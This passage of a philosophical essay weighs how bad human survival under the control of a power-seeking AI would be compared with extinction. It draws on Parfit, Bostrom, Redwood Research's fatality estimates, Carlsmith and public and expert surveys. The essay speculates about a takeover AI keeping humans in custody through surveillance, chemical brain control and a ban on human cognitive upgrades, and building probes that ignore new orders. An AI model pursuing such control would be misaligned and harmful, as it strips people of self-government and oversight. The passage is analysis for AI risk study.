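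These figures assume that nobody else takes anything during the delay. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses the term "affectable universe" for the region a civilisation can still influence, and physics alone determines how fast that region shrinks. But humans in custody have a competitor with a head start in the same region.

The competitor could move quickly. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, work out how a civilisation with fully automated industry might start settling every galaxy it could reach. It would begin with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use their power to mine the planet. The mined material would be made into mirrors orbiting the Sun, which would power more mining. If each batch takes five years to process and put in place, the process would use up Mercury in 31 years, with most of the mass mined in the last four. The mirrors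 would then power the launch of small self-copying machines towards other galaxies. In their most demanding design, two fusion-powered probes go to each of about 760 million galaxies at 80 percent of the speed of light, and the launches use six hours of the Sun's output, after allowing for losses.

Armstrong and Sandberg do not predict that anyone will do exactly this. Their machines are compatible with known physics, but nobody has built them. If the copying machines weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the fusion launches would need 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still negligible on the scale of Bostrom's brief delay. An AI whose goal was to take over the universe could send out all the machines it needed before the grandchildren of the people it took into custody had grown old, or within a few hundred generations at the latest.

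If f is the share of humanity's future still available at release, custody's position on the space baseline is about r × f. The table uses 10 percent for r.

| What humans can still use at release | Share of the future (f) | Position of custody |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, after a delay of a million years | 0.9998 | 0.1 |
| Half of the habitable planets | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 250 million planets in the Milky Way | 2.5 × 10^-8 | 2.5 × 10^-9 |
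| Earth alone | 10^-16 | 10^-16 |

If humans regained Earth but found the rest of the universe occupied, they would govern themselves, though on the total view their future would be no better than one in comfortable custody. Freedom to settle the Milky Way would give their future 250 million times as much value, but it would still be very close to extinction on Parfit's scale.

An AI could claim a galaxy without using it up. Bostrom suggests that it may be best to save most of the universe's energy until the universe is older and colder, when some computations become more efficient. An AI that did this might hold billions of galaxies for a very long time and use little of what they contained. If it then released humanity and handed over the galaxies, f could still be close to 1.

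The handover would depend on whether the probes accepted new orders, because released humans could not catch them in ships travelling at the same speed, though a radio signal could. If a probe has a thousand-year lead and travels at 99 percent of the speed of light, the signal overtakes it in about 99,000 years, long before the probe reaches even the nearest large galaxy. With a million-year lead, the signal needs about 99 million years, which is still soon enough for nearly all the galaxies within reach. So an AI that built its probes to accept new orders could still return most of the universe after launching them. An AI that feared tampering would build them to ignore such orders, and might then be unable to return the universe even if it changed its mind.

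### When custody becomes permanent

Bostrom counts a future as a flawed realisation only if nobody could feasibly put it right later. His miserable remnant is an existential catastrophe only "if not reversed". Custody that humans might realistically leave is therefore not yet a flawed realisation, however little value it has produced.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a similar condition for what they call permanent human disempowerment: humanity must lose both its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it. This could happen while people remain prosperous. Handing decisions to machines is not enough, because people might still be able to replace the machines or change the rules. Anyone who claims that the loss is permanent must also explain why each such remedy would fail.

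Part of the explanation for custody could be that people lose the ability to resist. Bostrom mentions constant surveillance and chemical control of the brain as techniques that might make a human regime impossible to overthrow, and an AI could use both. Entertainment might also work, as it does on the survivors in the *Taxonomy* scenario, who never find out what their rulers are planning. Loss of skill would make resistance even harder, since after a few generations there might be nobody who understands the machines that grow the food.

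Custody might also end because the AI fails, without anyone having to win a fight. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that stops working, perhaps because it has found a way to give itself unlimited reward without doing anything. But people could not operate or maintain the factories it left behind, and they might have to rebuild from primitive technology in the middle of violent conflict. They would be free, but they would still have to recover, much like the survivors of Parfit's war. If release and recovery each had an even chance, humanity would regain its future one time in four, and only if the probes had stopped working too.

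## What if human achievements matter more than the sum of happiness?

Someone who cares little about the sum of happiness can agree with Parfit about extinction and still reject nearly every position calculated so far. Parfit expected a second group to agree with him, people who care most about the ideal goods, meaning the sciences, the arts and progress towards a wholly just world-wide community. Extinction would prevent the highest achievements of these kinds. His example was moral philosophy without religion, which he thought might have the most progress ahead of it because many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960.

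After a war that killed 99 percent of people, the survivors' descendants could still make those achievements if civilisation recovered. Under AI control, universities and concert halls might never close, but an AI far more capable than any human might work on the same problems.

### Discoveries the AI has already made

When a scientist discovers something, a truth becomes known, people come to understand it, and somebody has worked it out for the first time. An AI that shared its results could give humans the knowledge and the understanding. People in custody might learn more physics in a decade than they would have discovered in a thousand years of peace, but they would lose the chance to discover it first.

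Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes a principle from the philosopher Thomas Hurka that could make AI control a severe loss for human achievement. On this principle, the first proof of a theorem or the first ascent of a mountain is the most valuable, and the value of repeating it shrinks to zero. If the AI's proofs count as first, human mathematicians could work for a billion years and add almost nothing, but if we compare humans only with other humans, the first human proof keeps its full value. Mogensen thinks it arguably makes sense to count firsts within a species if excellence means developing human nature, but he leaves open how to combine the achievements of different species.

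In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops Jonathan Bennett's thought that early extinction would be bad because humanity has important work to finish. The main example is science, since it has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature. Knutzen compares the generations to runners in a relay race, where the whole team wins although only one runner crosses the finish line. Knutzen does not discuss AI, but if humans survived under AI control, we would have to decide whether the AI is on the team. We might include it because humans built it, or exclude it because it took control by force.

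Knutzen accepts that once humanity had finished all its valuable projects, the need to complete them would no longer be a reason against extinction. If projects finished by an AI count as finished, an AI that completed science and published the results would remove one reason for wanting humanity to survive. Knutzen's other reasons would remain.

There might still be questions that the AI had no interest in. Chiang (2000), a short story in the journal *Nature*, imagines a world in which "metahumans" have far surpassed human scientists. In the story, human research is still worthwhile because humans might look for a way to upgrade their own minds gradually, which might never occur to the metahumans. Humans under an AI's control would have the same reason to continue their research, but an AI that wanted to stay in control would have a strong reason to stop them from researching such upgrades.

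### Art in a protected population

Competition from an AI seems to threaten human achievement less in art than in science. Knutzen doubts that art has a goal that artists get closer to, and repeats Picasso's reported remark on seeing the Lascaux cave paintings: "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." If that is right, the value of art lies in people continuing to make it. Even if an AI had written a thousand great symphonies, there would be others left for people to write, whereas one proof may be enough for a theorem. Some works are also too personal for anyone else to have made first, such as a poet's elegy for her own brother.

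The more serious worry, an old one that Mogensen describes, is that people will give up excellence for comfort and safety, as they do in *Brave New World*. But people on a protected planet would still fall in love, grow old and bury their parents, and their custody would be a subject no earlier artist had. Artists with comfortable patronage have also produced plenty of good work. That is some reason to think art could flourish, though nobody has seen a culture that was safe for even a thousand years.

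If art did decline, custody's position on the scale would depend on how we measure overall excellence. Hurka finds averaging, or something close to it, more plausible here than a sum. Mogensen gives the example of Francis Ford Coppola, whose film career would arguably have been a greater achievement if he had retired to make wine in 1980, just after *Apocalypse Now*. If we judge humanity the same way, a billion years of happy but mediocre custody would be worse than extinction, because it would lower the average set by earlier centuries. The same would be true of a mediocre peace. The total view avoids this result because happy lives always add to the sum.

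### Justice without self-government

An AI could end war and slavery and share out the Earth fairly. If justice concerns only what people have and how they treat each other, a society in the AI's custody might be more just than any in history. But Parfit's standard was a wholly just community. The AI can overrule everyone without anyone's consent, which is domination in Bales's sense even if it never uses this power. This domination might be an injustice even if people treated each other with perfect justice.

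If self-government is part of justice, a community in AI custody can come close to being wholly just but can never be wholly just. Someone who denies that self-government is part of justice would have to explain what is wrong with a human dictator who is as fair as the AI, or accept that there is nothing wrong with such a dictator.

Parfit also wrote of achievements in the *struggle* for a just world. If the AI imposed fair institutions, people would enjoy justice without having achieved it. Their moral thinking might also suffer. Parfit thought that belief in God had prevented the free development of moral reasoning. An AI that everyone treated as an infallible moral authority might have a similar effect, though Parfit did not make this comparison.

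It is less obvious that a lack of justice makes custody closer in value to extinction. Mogensen suggests that justice may be only the absence of injustice. If so, custody would be worse than extinction in this one respect, because an empty world has no injustice. Knutzen argues that fairness gives us a reason to build good institutions if people go on existing, but no reason to keep the species going. Parfit's second group has to reject both arguments, because it counts progress towards justice among the things that extinction would destroy.

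### A free culture and a shaped one

Suppose an AI keeps a billion people on an intact Earth for a billion years, as happy as they would have been in peace. In one case, it otherwise lets their civilisation develop in its own direction. In the other, it chooses what schools teach, which songs become popular and which religions die out, all to suit its own taste. The total view ranks the two cases equally. Both score 1 if humanity would have stayed on Earth in peace, and 10^-16 if it would have settled space, using Bostrom's biological estimate.

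For someone who values the ideal goods, the two populations could be nearly the whole scale apart. The first makes its own discoveries and mistakes. The second might produce beautiful work, but much of the credit would belong to the AI that shaped it.

Churches, kings and advertisers have shaped human culture too, so an AI's influence would differ partly in degree. But they were human, they had rivals, and people sometimes got rid of them. An AI without rivals could shape all of human culture for as long as its custody lasted.

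Even an AI that wanted to leave human culture alone would have to decide what to do with its knowledge. If it shared everything, human scientists would mostly read its findings instead of making their own discoveries, but if it shared nothing, children would die of diseases it could cure. It could answer only when people asked, but nearly all parents of a sick child would ask, and after medicine people would probably ask about physics. Keeping human culture completely free of its influence might therefore require the AI to be rather cruel, withholding cures even from people who ask for them.

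The AI might also shape the people themselves. Narrow perfectionism defines excellence as fully developing the capacities central to human nature. Mogensen tests this theory against the Eloi, the feeble descendants of humanity in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. If evolution had removed their higher faculties, they would not be failing to develop their nature, so the theory seems to imply that nothing regrettable had happened, which he finds hard to believe. On this theory, an AI could also breed incurious and obedient people without any loss of excellence. To explain why that would be terrible, we need a standard of excellence that stays the same when the species changes.

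### Why more planets do not multiply the value

Mogensen reads Parfit's remark about the highest achievements as a *maximax* criterion, which ranks worlds only by the best that anyone in them ever achieves. Parfit may not have meant anything so strict, but it shows how far the arithmetic can change. Extinction does not erase what people have already done. The bottom of the scale is therefore the best achievement so far, and the position becomes:

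**position = (best in custody − best so far) ÷ (best in peace − best so far)**

If nobody in custody ever surpassed what humans had done before the takeover, custody would be at 0, level with extinction, even after a billion happy years. If people in custody eventually reached the same height as people in peace, custody would be at 1. The formula doesn't include the number of planets, so ten thousand trillion Earths that all reached the same height would be worth no more than one.

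The natural reply is that a larger civilisation would produce greater achievements. It would have more people of extraordinary talent. It could also build instruments too big for one planet, because Bostrom says mature technology could gather far more matter and energy from space than from Earth and its surroundings.

The reply is surely right to some extent, but the gain might be modest. Suppose, for illustration, that the best achievement is proportional to the talent of the most talented person, and that talent follows a bell curve. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, and the most talented of them would be about 6.7 standard deviations above the average. The most talented of the 10^16 people in a billion years of custody would be at about 8.2, and the most talented of the 10^32 people in a settled universe would be at about 11.9. Custody would then be (8.2 − 6.7) ÷ (11.9 − 6.7),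 or roughly 0.3, of the way from extinction to peace, although it contains only one life for every 10^16 in peace.

If talent were instead so unequal that the best person's talent grew with the square root of the number of people, custody would be at about 10^-8. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, or whether talent is what limits achievement. Classical Athens had only a few hundred thousand inhabitants, and people still read its philosophers and stage its plays, but it could not have built a particle accelerator. On this view, custody may fall anywhere between extinction and peace, and its place depends more on what the AI allows than on how many stars it takes.

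### Humanity as a shared project

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of *Reasons and Persons*, Adams (1989) offers another alternative to adding up happiness. He doubts that we can rank whole futures as better or worse in the way Parfit does. He would start instead from a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, that the human race generally shares. It includes the search for knowledge, the hope for a more just and peaceful society, particular cultural traditions with all their historical accidents, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own.

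Adams thinks "quality of life" is too abstract to capture what people care about here. It draws attention to how good things are at particular moments and away from how we got there. A person cares about the shape of her whole life and its connection with her past, and Adams thinks the shape of human history matters in a similar way.

Adams does not write about AI, so the implications for custody are inferences. A free culture on Earth would carry on most of the project, because people would inherit languages, arguments and half-finished research, and pass them on. Hardly anything on his list requires a second planet, though humanity's loss of control over its future would damage the hope for a just society. A culture shaped by the AI would fare much worse, even with happier people and better music, because the AI's taste would have replaced the connection with the past. After a million years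 in custody, people whose culture had stayed free could resume their history on release, but if the AI had shaped their culture, they might have no history of their own to resume.

Adams adds that even beings from another planet would owe the human project respect if they had some understanding of it. An AI that had learned from human writing would presumably understand it quite well. If Adams is right, such an AI would wrong humanity by remaking its culture, however pleasant the result. This is a claim about how the AI ought to act, so it does not determine where survival under AI control falls on Parfit's scale.

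He also proposes, in Parfit's own terms, that once enough people are alive at a time, adding more people with the same average quality of life does not make the outcome better. He names no exact threshold, but he puts the world's population at four billion and finds it hard to see why more people would be an improvement. If one billion were enough, settling 10^16 planets for a billion years would be no better than living on Earth for a billion years, unless the settlers lived better lives. Custody with ordinary welfare would then rise from 10^-16 to 1. If the threshold were four billion, and value grew in proportion to population up to it, custody would be at 0.25.

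In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) defends a milder view, that extra people are worth more when the population is small than when it is large. Custody would also rank higher on this view than on the total view, but how much higher would depend on how quickly the value of extra people falls as the population grows. Neither proposal needs the ideal goods, so a reader who cares only about welfare can also deny that empty planets make custody nearly worthless.

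### Descendants or successors

Near the end of his life, Parfit returned to the long future. In *On What Matters*, Parfit (2011) wrote that we live during "the hinge of history" and will soon have greater powers to transform ourselves and our successors. He thought that if humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. In the third volume, Parfit (2017) added that future humans, or "supra-humans", might achieve great goods that we cannot yet imagine. If we are the only rational beings in the universe, he thought, it matters even more whether we have "descendants or successors" during the billions of years to come.

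These remarks make custody look worse than it did when the comparison rested on Parfit's billion years on Earth. People who cannot leave the planet cannot protect themselves by spreading out, and they may miss the goods he hoped for. This is an inference too, but a fairly safe one if those goods depend on settling space or on minds greater than ours.

Parfit's word "successors" could also support the opposite conclusion. If the AI that took over counts as our successor, lives a life worth living and creates great things, much of what he hoped for might still happen. Custody, and even human extinction, could then be almost as good as peace. But Parfit wrote of successors who might "live lives" and give even those who had suffered most reasons to be glad that the universe exists. A machine without experiences would hardly qualify, and he probably would not have welcomed an AI that seized power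 from the people who made it.

Bostrom, who counts any intelligent life that began on Earth as humanity, says that permanently preventing humans from transforming their biological nature might be an existential catastrophe. An AI custodian would have a motive to prevent it, since people who became as intelligent as the AI could threaten its control. The AI could let people keep their orchestras and physics departments but forbid the one change that would let them achieve much more. For someone who cares most about the highest achievements, even custody that left people free and comfortable might therefore rank far below peace.

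## How do the public and writers on AI takeover rank survival without control?

In 1984, Parfit supposed that most people would disagree with him and find the gap between peace and the death of 99 percent greater than the gap between 99 percent and extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked the British and American public and students at Oxford a version of his question, and most answered as he had expected. The study did not mention survival under AI control, but people's reasons for choosing one gap over the other are relevant to where they might rank it.

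### Which gap people find greater

About 2,500 people took part. Most compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. They first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

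Schubert and colleagues lowered Parfit's 99 percent to 80 to make recovery more plausible. For people who compare the outcomes by deaths, this also shrinks the first gap from 99 times the second to four times. Both effects should make people more likely to agree with Parfit, so if most people disagree with him here, at least as many would probably disagree on his original question.

Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third kept the human deaths and added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. The last described a future without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would enjoy for a very long time unless it went extinct. The table covers only participants who ranked the outcomes as expected. It gives the percentage of them who found the second gap greater, and the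 rest found the first gap greater.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human deaths, no further prompt | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebra deaths | 44 | 35 | not asked |
| Sterility instead of death | 47 | 29 | not asked |
| Human deaths, with a reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | not asked |
| Human deaths, with a very good future for survivors | 77 | 67 | 77 |

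Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims, which draws their attention to the immediate deaths and away from the future. The zebra and sterility versions weaken that feeling, and more people then choose the second gap, though among Americans the effect of sterility was too small to be statistically significant. A one-paragraph reminder of the future has a similar effect. But 61 percent of Americans who read it still found the first gap greater, so forgetting about the future can't be the whole explanation.

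The jump in the last row may have causes other than the quality of the future, to which Schubert and colleagues attribute it. People given this version also read that humanity "eventually recovers to its original size", whereas the reminder had only left recovery possible. On the total view, certain recovery is what makes the second gap so large. They also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which might move someone who cares more about the ideal goods than about happiness.

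The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, which was 17 percent of the British public and 34 percent of the students in the basic version. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 22 percent did not think human extinction would be bad. The total view depends on the claim that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. When asked about this claim, the same Americans gave an average answer barely above the midpoint of the scale.

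Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking judged the second gap to be greater, without being reminded of the future. The sample is small and came partly through the Effective Altruism Newsletter, whose readers are more likely than most people to know Parfit's argument.

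### How urgent people find extinction

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and how much governments should do about it. They did not ask people to compare the two gaps. The answers come from four American samples and one Chinese sample, collected between July 2022 and March 2024.

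In each of three surveys, 66 to 70 percent of respondents said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 7 to 9 percent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were that extinction would destroy all human progress, that we have a duty to protect future generations, and that the people who died would suffer.

The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 percent. But the median American thought the chance would have to reach 30 percent before preventing extinction should be governments' highest priority, and the median Chinese participant thought it would have to reach 40 percent. When 251 Americans ranked eight social problems, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead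 of transport and car crashes.

In two experiments, researchers tried to change these priorities. In the first, some participants began by considering a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The comparison made the scale of extinction more vivid, and the chance they required fell from a median of 20 percent to 9.5 percent. Yet they gave extinction no more priority over other problems than the control group did. In the second experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most learned the method, but their priorities did not differ from those of people without the training.

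Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be fairly fixed, though they do not rule out that people already roughly weigh probability against harm. Either way, a calculation with 10^34 life-years on one side would probably not change many minds about custody.

### What the answers suggest about custody

Neither paper asked about custody, so any application to it is guesswork, and the results point in two directions.

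Suppose first that people judge mainly by deaths. An outcome's position on a scale from extinction (0) to peace (1) is then the share of people who survive. The catastrophe that kills 80 percent is at 0.2, and Parfit's war is at 0.01. Custody that began without killing would be at 1. If 35 percent of people died in the takeover, as Redwood Research guesses for takeovers that stop short of extinction, custody would be at 0.65. Someone who judged this way would find it bizarre that the total view, on the space baseline, ranks the war above a peaceful life under an AI if recovery is more likely than release.

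The sterility version supports this reading. If everyone became sterile, nobody would die early, but human history would end with the present generation. Yet 53 percent of the British participants and 71 percent of the Americans found the step from nobody being sterile to 80 percent worse than the step from 80 percent to everyone. If the end of all later generations does not dominate their judgment, the loss of other planets probably would not either, since people in custody would still have grandchildren.

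However, when participants were told that the future would be very good, about three quarters of the British and two thirds of the Americans agreed with Parfit. They evidently think that a good enough future can matter more than the deaths of most people alive, so they might also mind if an AI took that future away.

The study does not show whether participants would think custody rules out the good future it described. That future included an end to war, crime and sadness, and people "much happier than they are today", but the description did not specify who would be in charge. A participant who pictured a kind AI providing all of that on Earth might rank custody right next to peace. Another might object that a future better "in every conceivable way" surely includes freedom.

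The reasons that Coleman and colleagues collected are similarly ambiguous. If AI kept humans in comfortable custody, nobody would have to die in pain, and human progress so far would survive in libraries and in people's heads. It is less clear that the survivors could add much to it. The duty to future generations might require only that they exist and live well, or it might also require leaving them some control over their own affairs.

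A survey about custody would have to specify how many people live, how well and for how long, because custody's rank depends heavily on these details. It would also have to say what peace would have led to. Otherwise, one participant might compare custody with another century of ordinary life and a second with a settled galaxy, and they could give opposite answers while agreeing about everything that matters. It would be especially useful to ask people to choose between comfortable custody and the 99 percent war, because the total view on the space baseline seems most likely to conflict with common sense in that choice.

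### Why some writers think survival matters little

People who write about AI takeover mostly reason like the 71 participants who had chosen existential risk as their cause. These writers look first at the long-term future, so some treat whether humans survive a takeover as almost a side issue.

The Redwood Research essay on fatalities is a clear example. Its guesses, a 25 percent chance of extinction and the deaths of 35 percent of people otherwise, imply that about half of the people alive would die in expectation:

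**0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51**

Industrial expansion accounts for most of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points. An AI that did not care about people would build factories and power plants until Earth was uninhabitable. About 5 more points come from AIs that kill people to make the takeover easier, and 4 from AIs that want people dead or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

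Yet Redwood Research thinks moderate disagreement about these numbers should change little in practice. It argues that, on typical worldviews, learning that a takeover had a 90 percent rather than a 10 percent chance of causing extinction probably should not change someone's actions much. The future would be much less good in either case, because AIs would control what happened beyond Earth.

Whether that is right depends on how much value survival keeps. Let e be the chance that a takeover causes extinction, and let c be the position of custody if it does not. The expected loss from a takeover, as a share of the value of peace, is then:

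**e + (1 − e) × (1 − c)**

The table assumes the base case, in which a billion people live on an intact Earth for a billion years.

| Chance that takeover causes extinction | Expected loss, Earth-only baseline | Expected loss, space baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.10 | almost 1 |
| 25 percent | 0.25 | almost 1 |
| 90 percent | 0.90 | almost 1 |

On the space baseline, the chance of extinction hardly matters because custody is almost as bad as extinction. On the Earth-only baseline, a takeover with a 90 percent chance of extinction is nine times as bad as one with a 10 percent chance. The claim that this probability matters little is therefore reasonable only for someone who already expects peace to lead to something far larger than life on Earth. It is also hard to accept for anyone who counts only people alive today, because a takeover expected to kill 90 percent of them instead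 of 25 percent would mean another 5.2 billion expected deaths.

One critic thinks the essay makes survival look too likely, but he welcomed its emphasis on common ground. He wrote that both sides agree a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave humans as something like zoo animals. He expects any weak concern for people to become distorted. An AI that slightly valued humans would probably find something it valued more than existing humans, and if existing humans were what it liked best, the result would probably be bad. He also doubts that AIs would save people in order to sell copies of them to aliens, and suspects that most people would call much of that process death.

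The two sides disagree about whether humans would survive, but both rank survival without control near the bottom. The comparison with a zoo suggests why, though it combines two complaints, and one can apply without the other. Zoo animals have no say in their future, and neither would humans in any kind of custody. Many zoo animals also live in cramped enclosures that suit them badly, which need not be true of a billion people with a whole planet.

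The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AI development continues on its current course and soon produces AIs that can advance technology without human help, humans will probably survive, live well and never regain control. People drive species to extinction when preserving them would require a large sacrifice, and make farm animals suffer because they want something from them. A technologically mature AI would have no use for humans, so it would have no reason to make them miserable as a side effect. If it cared about them even slightly, it could let them live as well as their share of resources allowed. The essay compares humans in this position to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which people would probably not let die out if saving it were safe and required almost no sacrifice.

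A reply below the essay, apparently by its author, gives perhaps a 20 percent chance of extinction, perhaps a 2 percent chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, and a 1 percent chance of a future badly at odds with what people would have wanted. That leaves about 77 percent for comfortable disempowerment. Not all of that 77 percent is custody as defined here, because the essay's "future of humanity" may consist largely of digital minds and need not include anyone living on Earth.

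The essay argues that even this comfortable future would be a great loss. Individuals could never grow to match the strongest AIs, because a given amount of matter can support only so much thinking. In the very distant future, when energy runs short everywhere, a civilisation with a tiny share would have to shrink or end sooner. The essay therefore favours waiting. If humanity took a thousand years to build such AIs safely, it might keep nearly everything. At the rate Ord gives for galaxies receding out of reach, humanity would lose only about one part in five million of the future by waiting that long.

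This argument for waiting is strongest on the space baseline. On the Earth-only baseline, humans who lived well for a billion years without control would have lost no welfare, and the main reason for waiting would be the 20 percent chance of extinction. People alive now also have a reason not to wait, because they would miss whatever medicine advanced AI might bring. The essay argues that people who took this reason seriously would be more interested in having their bodies frozen for later revival.

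### What it costs an AI to spare Earth

Optimism about survival rests largely on the claim that by sparing Earth, an AI would give up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Most of that loss would come from delay, not from forgoing Earth's own resources. To avoid boiling the oceans, the AI would have to build more of its early industry in space, where it might grow more slowly at first, and galaxies would keep receding beyond its reach in the meantime.

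A figure like this could come from Ord's rate for receding galaxies, about one part in five billion a year. In discussion, the Redwood Research essay's author put the delay from leaving Earth intact at under three years, and probably under one. A three-year delay would lose 6 × 10^-10 of the total and a one-year delay 2 × 10^-10, both below a billionth. Moving everyone into shelters before wrecking the planet would probably take less than a month, for a loss of under 2 × 10^-11.

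Humans receive much less than the AI gives up. On Bostrom's biological estimate, Earth is one of roughly 10^16 habitable planets. A year's delay therefore loses the AI about two million times Earth's share of the whole. Letting humans keep the Sun as well adds almost nothing, since it is one of some 3 × 10^19 stars.

| | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|
| Lost to the AI by a three-year delay | 6 × 10^-10 |
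| Lost to the AI by a one-year delay | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Kept by humans: one habitable planet | 10^-16 |

A billionth is still an enormous absolute amount. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts about four billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could colonise, so a year's delay loses nearly one galaxy. One reader of the Redwood Research essay thought this undermined its case. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one percent of her fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that cared slightly about humans might always prefer another galaxy.

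The author replied that caring slightly can mean either having a weak preference, which any larger benefit outweighs, or being willing to give up a small fraction of what one has, however much that is. People often care in the second way. He thought even fairly committed utilitarians would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He considers it about as likely as not that an AI would have this kind of kindness, and puts slightly more weight on the chance that somebody else would give it something in return for sparing us.

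That answers the objection if AIs come to care the way people do, which is the point in dispute. Critics can add that an AI with many slight motives might have some harmful ones. It might slightly want to preserve humans, but also slightly want to make Earth the most beautiful or law-abiding planet possible, which could leave no room for people. A commenter on the other essay observed that billionaires could give any stranger a few dollars without noticing the loss, but rarely do. The likely reply is that humanity is far more conspicuous than one stranger, and people do spend money on saving pandas.

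Optimists argue that an AI would give up little by sparing Earth, because Earth is such a small part of what it wants. If they are right, the same fact explains why custody ranks so low on the space baseline. If value is proportional to resources, an AI that gives humans a share s of the reachable universe puts them at about s on the scale. Humans left with only Earth would have a tiny share of what they could have had, so custody ranks close to extinction.

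If a more generous AI gave humans a billionth of the universe it could reach, to use as they liked, they would have about four galaxies. That would put them 10^-9 of the way from extinction to peace, which is ten million times as far as with Earth alone but still next to extinction. To bring them halfway, the AI would have to give up half of everything it could reach, and a slight motive would not be enough for that.

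Redwood Research estimates perhaps a 30 percent chance that an AI would have a much stronger motive to keep humans alive, enough to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on doing so. Even a 1 percent chance that it gave humans a thousandth of the universe would add 10^-5 to their expected share, a hundred billion times what the Earth alone contributes. Someone who accepts the space baseline should therefore care much more about whether an AI would share the universe than about whether it would spare the Earth. Sharing the universe would go beyond custody, since humans would have a future in space.

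On the Earth-only baseline, by contrast, the AI gives up less than a billionth of what it wants, and humans keep everything they would have used. The same concession can be almost worthless or almost perfect for humans depending on the baseline, so we can't judge its value to them by how much the AI gives up.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

Many writers on AI risk have defined the catastrophe as a loss of human control, whether or not humanity survives. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in April 2021, makes an argument for concern with six premises. The fifth is that AI systems seeking power will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this "will constitute an existential catastrophe". Neither premise requires anyone to die. Carlsmith put the chance that all six were true by 2070 at about 5 percent, and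 by May 2022 had raised it to more than 10 percent.

Following Ord, Carlsmith counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically have. On that definition, the sixth premise is a claim about value, and whether it is true depends on the future humans would otherwise have had. Disempowerment that left humans a thriving Earth would easily satisfy the premise if they would otherwise have settled the universe. If they would have stayed on Earth anyway, the premise would need support from something other than total welfare, such as the value of self-government. Carlsmith acknowledges that the premise can be questioned. He does not assume that humans should always keep power, and objects specifically to losing it to systems that have escaped our control.

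Some utilitarians object that the sixth premise favours the human species, because an AI civilisation might itself have great value. If they are right, extinction and custody are both much less bad than the space baseline implies.

Researchers surveying experts have also combined extinction and disempowerment in one question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16 percent.

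These numbers combine the chance of extinction with the chance of custody, though they are easy to mistake for the chance that AI kills everyone. One researcher might expect a 5 percent chance of extinction and no chance of custody. Another might expect a 1 percent chance of extinction and a 4 percent chance of custody, with humans living comfortably under an AI forever. Both would answer 5 percent. Even the paper discusses the results under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

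The word "similarly" also leaves each respondent to decide whether survival under AI control is severe enough to count. Someone who thinks a comfortable life without control is much better than extinction might leave it out, while someone who thinks losing the chance to settle space is nearly as bad as extinction would include it. The answers therefore mix predictions about what AI will do with opinions about how bad that would be, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

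The wording also affected the answers in a way that is hard to justify. Other respondents gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcomes. Their median was 10 percent, twice that for the broader question, even though this is only one way AI advances could cause those outcomes and so cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a survey this sensitive to wording is a poor guide to small differences in probability.

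The combined question does not separate extinction from survival without control. If the median 5 percent were entirely a chance of AI takeover, and Redwood Research's guess about extinction applied to it, extinction would account for 1.25 percentage points and survival without control for the other 3.75. Adding them together would be harmless on the space baseline, because both outcomes lose almost everything. On the Earth-only baseline with good custody, the combined figure would make the expected loss look four times as large as it is.

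Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between extinction, permanent disempowerment and an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and ask for separate evidence for each. Anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction has to explain why scattered populations would fail to survive or adapt anywhere. Arguing for permanent disempowerment doesn't require this, but it does require ruling out every realistic way for humans to regain control. If experts answered these questions separately, we would at least know which outcome worried them.
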